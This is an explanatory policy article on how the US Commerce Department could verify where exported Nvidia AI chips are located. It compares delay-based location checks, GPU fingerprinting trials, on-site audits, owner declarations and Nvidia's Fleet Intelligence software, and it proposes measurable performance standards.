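The June text requires a mechanism to show whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, but the mechanism need not identify the country the chip is in. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described a more demanding aim. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that she said exported chips should carry a tag "so we can tell what country it goes to".

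For a chip in Singapore, ruling out China is fairly easy because China is far away, but Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border. If the check assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply in under 1 millisecond to show that a chip was still on the Vietnamese side. That time includes computing the signature. More landmarks help because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap, though a landmark that gets only slow replies adds little.

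Scher and Thiergart say ping-based tracking has "relatively low precision". O'Gara and colleagues say that network-based checks are not sufficient on their own, and discuss using satellite links to locate chips near sensitive borders more accurately. The chip's owner would probably have to install antennas, and the verifier would have to pay for satellite access, so sending an inspector might be simpler for a data center in Hanoi, for example.

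### What the result depends on

Even a fast reply is good evidence only if several assumptions hold:

- **The key has stayed in the chip.** Otherwise a good reply shows only where the device with the copied key is.
- **The landmarks are trustworthy and close enough.** An attacker who took control of a landmark could falsify its measurements.
- **The firmware is honest.** The chip must sign only genuine challenges and must not give its key to other software.
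- **The verifier knows which chips to expect.** A landmark can't notice that a chip is missing unless somebody has recorded its sale and where it belongs.

The evidence on the first assumption is mixed. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself, is very small, and is difficult to remove without highly specialized tools. But Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing features, which protect these keys, to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access.

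Both can be right, because an attack that is too expensive for a trader with 50 chips may be affordable for a government that wants 50,000. Each chip has its own key, so physical extraction must be repeated for every chip and stays expensive in bulk, unlike a software attack.

Firmware is a concern on older chips. H100s appear to have protection against "rollback", in which someone reinstalls old firmware that lacks a later repair, but Scher and Thiergart think this protection is probably not secure enough and say new chips could be needed. A firmware update could add a location check to the H100s already abroad, but if they are right, a determined holder might be able to undo it.

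The landmarks would be cheap. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, estimated that a network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, according to Transformer. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, and the firmware might cost less than $1 million to develop. Estimates of the time needed vary more. IAPS has suggested as little as six months, Avellar and Grunewald count the method among those that officials and companies could implement in about a year, and Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years.

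The check also can't begin until someone installs the chip and connects it to a network. Transformer reports that investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit, along established trade routes. Grunewald told the publication that a shell company or distributor often imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. Such a chip might never send a first reply. Commerce could still learn something from the missing reply if the exporter had to register each chip and the buyer had to connect it by a fixed date. Without a deadline, Commerce couldn't tell a missing chip from one in a warehouse.

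### What the published trials tested

In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed how to verify the location of AI hardware as an unanswered research question. Two demonstrations have followed, but neither settles how well a location check works against someone trying to defeat it.

The first was the software engineers' prototype on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports that it used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, as its landmarks, which suggests that a verifier could rent a landmark network instead of building one. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". Neither source reports how many chips the engineers tested, how far the estimates were from the true locations, or whether anyone tried to cheat. The demonstration is evidence that the method can run on an existing chip, but nobody could calculate an error rate from it.

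The second has much better data but addresses a narrower question. Wayne Tee of Pivotal Research and Jonathan Happel of TamperSec wanted to identify a chip without relying on a key that someone might extract. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. Their program makes the many processing units inside a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it serves as a fingerprint. The landmark sends a different starting number, or "seed", each time, so an old fingerprint can't be reused as a reply.

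Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as reference fingerprints and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They matched a single run to the correct chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). When they took the better match from two runs, accuracy rose to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

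These results cover only a chip's identity, not its location. Tee and Happel say more research is needed on whether fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and changes in temperature. They also haven't shown that an attacker couldn't imitate a chip or make the program run faster.

Timing may be the hardest part. Each run of the fingerprint test took about 2.9 seconds. If the run time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, long enough for light in fiber to travel 2,900 kilometers and back. That is farther than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognize that inconsistent run times could hide a move, but they give no figure for the variation. A designer could use the slow fingerprint test to confirm the chip's identity and a separate, fast exchange to measure distance, but would then have to prove that the same chip had answered both.

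Newsroom America quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association as calling the bill's tracking mandates "untested". That description is therefore fair, at least if it means untested against a skilled opponent.

### How inspections and signed declarations compare

Audits and owners' signed declarations, which the June text also lets Commerce accept, depend on people more than on the chip.

In an on-site audit, inspectors compare serial numbers at a data center with the records of what the buyer received. They need to check only a random sample. If 10% of the chips at a large site are missing, checking 30 serial numbers gives about a 96% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to check about 300 to raise it to 95%. An audit is therefore likely to detect the removal of a whole shipment but will often miss chips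 removed a few at a time.

This arithmetic holds only if the inspectors can recognize a genuine chip. In a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro, American prosecutors alleged that the smugglers had set out nonworking replicas of servers already in China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the replicas carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that about $510 million in equipment went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. No court had found the defendants guilty when Exame reported the case.

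Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the equipment works, look for altered labels and verify the identity of the people showing them around. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it sign a challenge, because the inspector can see where the chip is and the signature identifies it.

An audit can also miss whatever the customer doesn't show. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that is under investigation and denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that he said "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". In December he told senators that Nvidia had been unable to inspect some shipments. Both statements could be true, since a complete count of the chips in a customer's data centers doesn't include chips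 that never arrived. To find such a gap, the auditor has to start with the number of chips sold.

Gaps in record-keeping make location checks harder to rely on. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's license and export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many it has now. BIS doesn't generally require inventory logs, but it does require them, along with reports twice a year, from data centers in one of its preapproved programs.

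They also propose a test that doesn't require an inspector to travel. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or commercial office. An owner who had sold the chips to China would have little time to get them back. The burden on honest owners might be small, because data centers already replace broken chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that about 0.45% had to be physically replaced each year. But the embassy would need secure storage and staff who could spot a fake, and BIS would need a registry of chips and their owners.

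A signed declaration costs the least and provides the least direct evidence. Under current law, Nvidia and server makers are generally not liable when a reseller diverts chips unless they knew it was planned, though they must inquire if they see warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. A declaration can strengthen this system by making a particular company answerable for particular chips. Its value depends on who signs. It is a serious deterrent for an American cloud provider with property and executives in the United States, but not for a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment.

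| | Delay-based check | On-site audit | Owner's declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a pass establishes** | A device with the chip's key is within a calculated distance | Equipment that the inspector accepts as genuine is at the site | A company has accepted responsibility for saying the chips are there |
| **How long the result is good for** | The moment of the reply, though the verifier can repeat the check daily | The day of the visit | The date of signing, unless the signer keeps monitoring the chips |
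| **What a smuggler has to fake** | The chip's reply or the landmark's measurements | Equipment, labels or people | A document |
| **Chips in transit or storage** | No coverage | Covered if an inspector goes there | Covered if the declaration includes them |
| **Sites cut off from outside networks** | Needs a new connection | Works | Works |

Avellar and Grunewald rate both delay-based checks and on-site inspections as highly effective, and remote video inspections as moderately effective because someone could stage or synthesize the video. They give no measured error rates for any of the three methods. They mainly recommend combining methods, using delay-based checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This makes sense because the methods have different weaknesses. If a smuggler used a copied key to pass the delay-based checks, an inspector would still find an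 empty rack. Replica servers might fool the inspector, but the smuggler would still need a way to sign the challenges in the delay-based checks.

### What Nvidia built

Fleet Intelligence is the best available example of what a chipmaker produces when it chooses the design itself. Nvidia developed it when no law required any particular result, so it shows what the company was willing to offer voluntarily but not how it would respond to a performance standard.

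Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as a way for data center operators to watch power use, temperature and faults. The company's first description, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, called it optional and said customers would install it themselves. The software could read data from the chips but not change how they worked. Nvidia also said its chips had no hardware tracking technology.

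That month Reuters reported, according to Exame, that Nvidia had technology that used the delay-based method, estimating which country a chip was in from the time it took to communicate with the company's servers. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, but its technical introduction, *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, did not describe a delay-based location check. Customers can view their chips by the physical or cloud location in which they enrolled them.

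Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool includes remote attestation. Every day, or on demand, the chip signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but it doesn't show where the chip is. Nvidia offers attestation on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Hopper chips can still report data through the tool, but without attestation to confirm their identity.

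A customer also has more control over a program on its own server than over a key inside a chip, even if the program's source code is public. If the location comes from ordinary data the server reports, the verifier has to trust the server's owner. Nvidia could reduce that problem by having the chip sign challenges from several landmarks, and it may already do so in a version it hasn't described publicly.

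While Nvidia's monitoring software was voluntary, a smuggler could avoid it by not installing it, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that it was unlikely to be a meaningful control on smuggling. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had begun requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to use the software if they wanted to become official partners. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which gives providers a reason to accept the requirement. Participation was otherwise still voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user, according to Tom's Hardware.

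Nvidia gave no start date when it announced the wider requirement for foreign neoclouds on November 30. It promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, but TecnoAndroid points out that it didn't explain how it would verify location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty.

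Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* observes that Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 covered chips means little without the total number of chips the requirement is meant to reach. If all the covered chips belong to foreign neoclouds, the tool covers about half of their Nvidia chips if they have 200,000 in total, but only about 5% if they have 2 million. Nvidia has not said how many of the covered chips belong to foreign neoclouds.

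Even a complete count of neoclouds would leave out other buyers, including the resellers and shell companies that handle many smuggled chips. A neocloud could also buy 10,000 chips and enroll only 9,000. The dashboard shows servers whose chips the customer has enrolled, according to Nvidia's *User Interface Guide*, so the other 1,000 would not appear. Nvidia could identify them by comparing enrolled serial numbers with its sales records, but it sells many chips through server makers and distributors and may not know the final buyer.

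Nvidia has published no test of how accurately its monitoring system, Fleet Intelligence, locates a chip or how well it resists tampering, and there is no sign of an independent test. Nvidia built the system, gave it away and got it running on a large number of chips within a year, but left out the information a regulator would most need, which nothing obliged the company to provide.

### What a performance standard could measure

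Commerce could require that information without choosing the mechanism, much as the FCC set an accuracy target for locating emergency callers and let carriers choose the technology. "Reliable verification" would be defined by four measurements. The pass marks below are illustrative, and Commerce would need trial data to set real ones.

| Measure | Definition | Illustrative pass mark | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
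| **False-alarm rate** | Share of properly located chips that trigger an investigation in a year | Below 0.1% | Run the mechanism on chips at known sites |
| **Missed-diversion rate** | Share of diverted chips that the mechanism never flags | Below 5% | Have testers move chips and try to hide it |
| **Time to detection** | Time between a chip's diversion and the alarm | 14 days or less | Time the alarms in the same trials |
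| **Cost of defeating the check** | An attacker's spending per chip, for a stated number of chips | More than a smuggler would gain per chip, at 10,000 chips | Pay an independent team to attack it and record the cost |

The number of false alarms depends heavily on whether a failure rate is yearly or weekly. If 0.1% of 100,000 compliant chips failed each year, officials would have 100 cases to investigate, but if 0.1% failed every week, they would have about 5,200 a year. BIS could not visit that many sites. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. A mechanism should therefore repeat a failed check automatically, and perhaps request a video inspection, before anyone opens an investigation.

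Tee and Happel's two-run method made no errors on the 24 chips tested, but the confidence interval still includes error rates of up to 1.5%. At that rate, a daily check of 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 errors a day. The true rate may be far lower, but confirming that would require testing more chips.

Staged diversions can provide an estimate of the missed-diversion rate, which real smuggling can't. If testers secretly moved 60 chips and the mechanism caught every one, Commerce could be about 95% confident that the true miss rate was below 5%, at least for diversions like those in the test. Some of the test chips should disappear before installation, since a check that covers only connected chips would otherwise score too well. The testers should also include people with the skills and equipment of a well-funded smuggler, because a mechanism that catches amateurs might miss every professional.

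The time limit would affect audits most. If inspectors visit once a year and chips leave at random times, a missing chip will go unnoticed for six months on average. An annual audit would therefore need other monitoring between visits to meet a two-week limit. A delay-based check that runs daily and allows three days for network failures could raise an alarm within four days. For chips that have not yet come online, the time limit could start when the buyer misses the deadline for a first reply.

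The cost per chip of defeating a location check falls as the number of chips rises. Suppose developing an attack costs $2 million and using it costs another $100 per chip. For ten chips, the total is $200,100 each, enough to deter almost any smuggler. For 10,000 chips, it is $300 each. That would be a minor expense, since the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's estimate of smuggling into China in 2024 implies a value of roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. A pass mark therefore has to specify the number of chips. Otherwise, a chipmaker could make a weak design look strong by reporting the cost of defeating the check on a single chip.

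Commerce could apply the same four measurements to audits and declarations. A replica server that fooled an inspector would count as a missed diversion, and the price of making replicas would count as the cost of defeating the audit. Companies could then use any combination of methods that met the thresholds. An attack tends to get cheaper once someone has worked out how to do it, so Commerce would have to repeat the tests and withdraw approval if the cost of an attack fell below the threshold.
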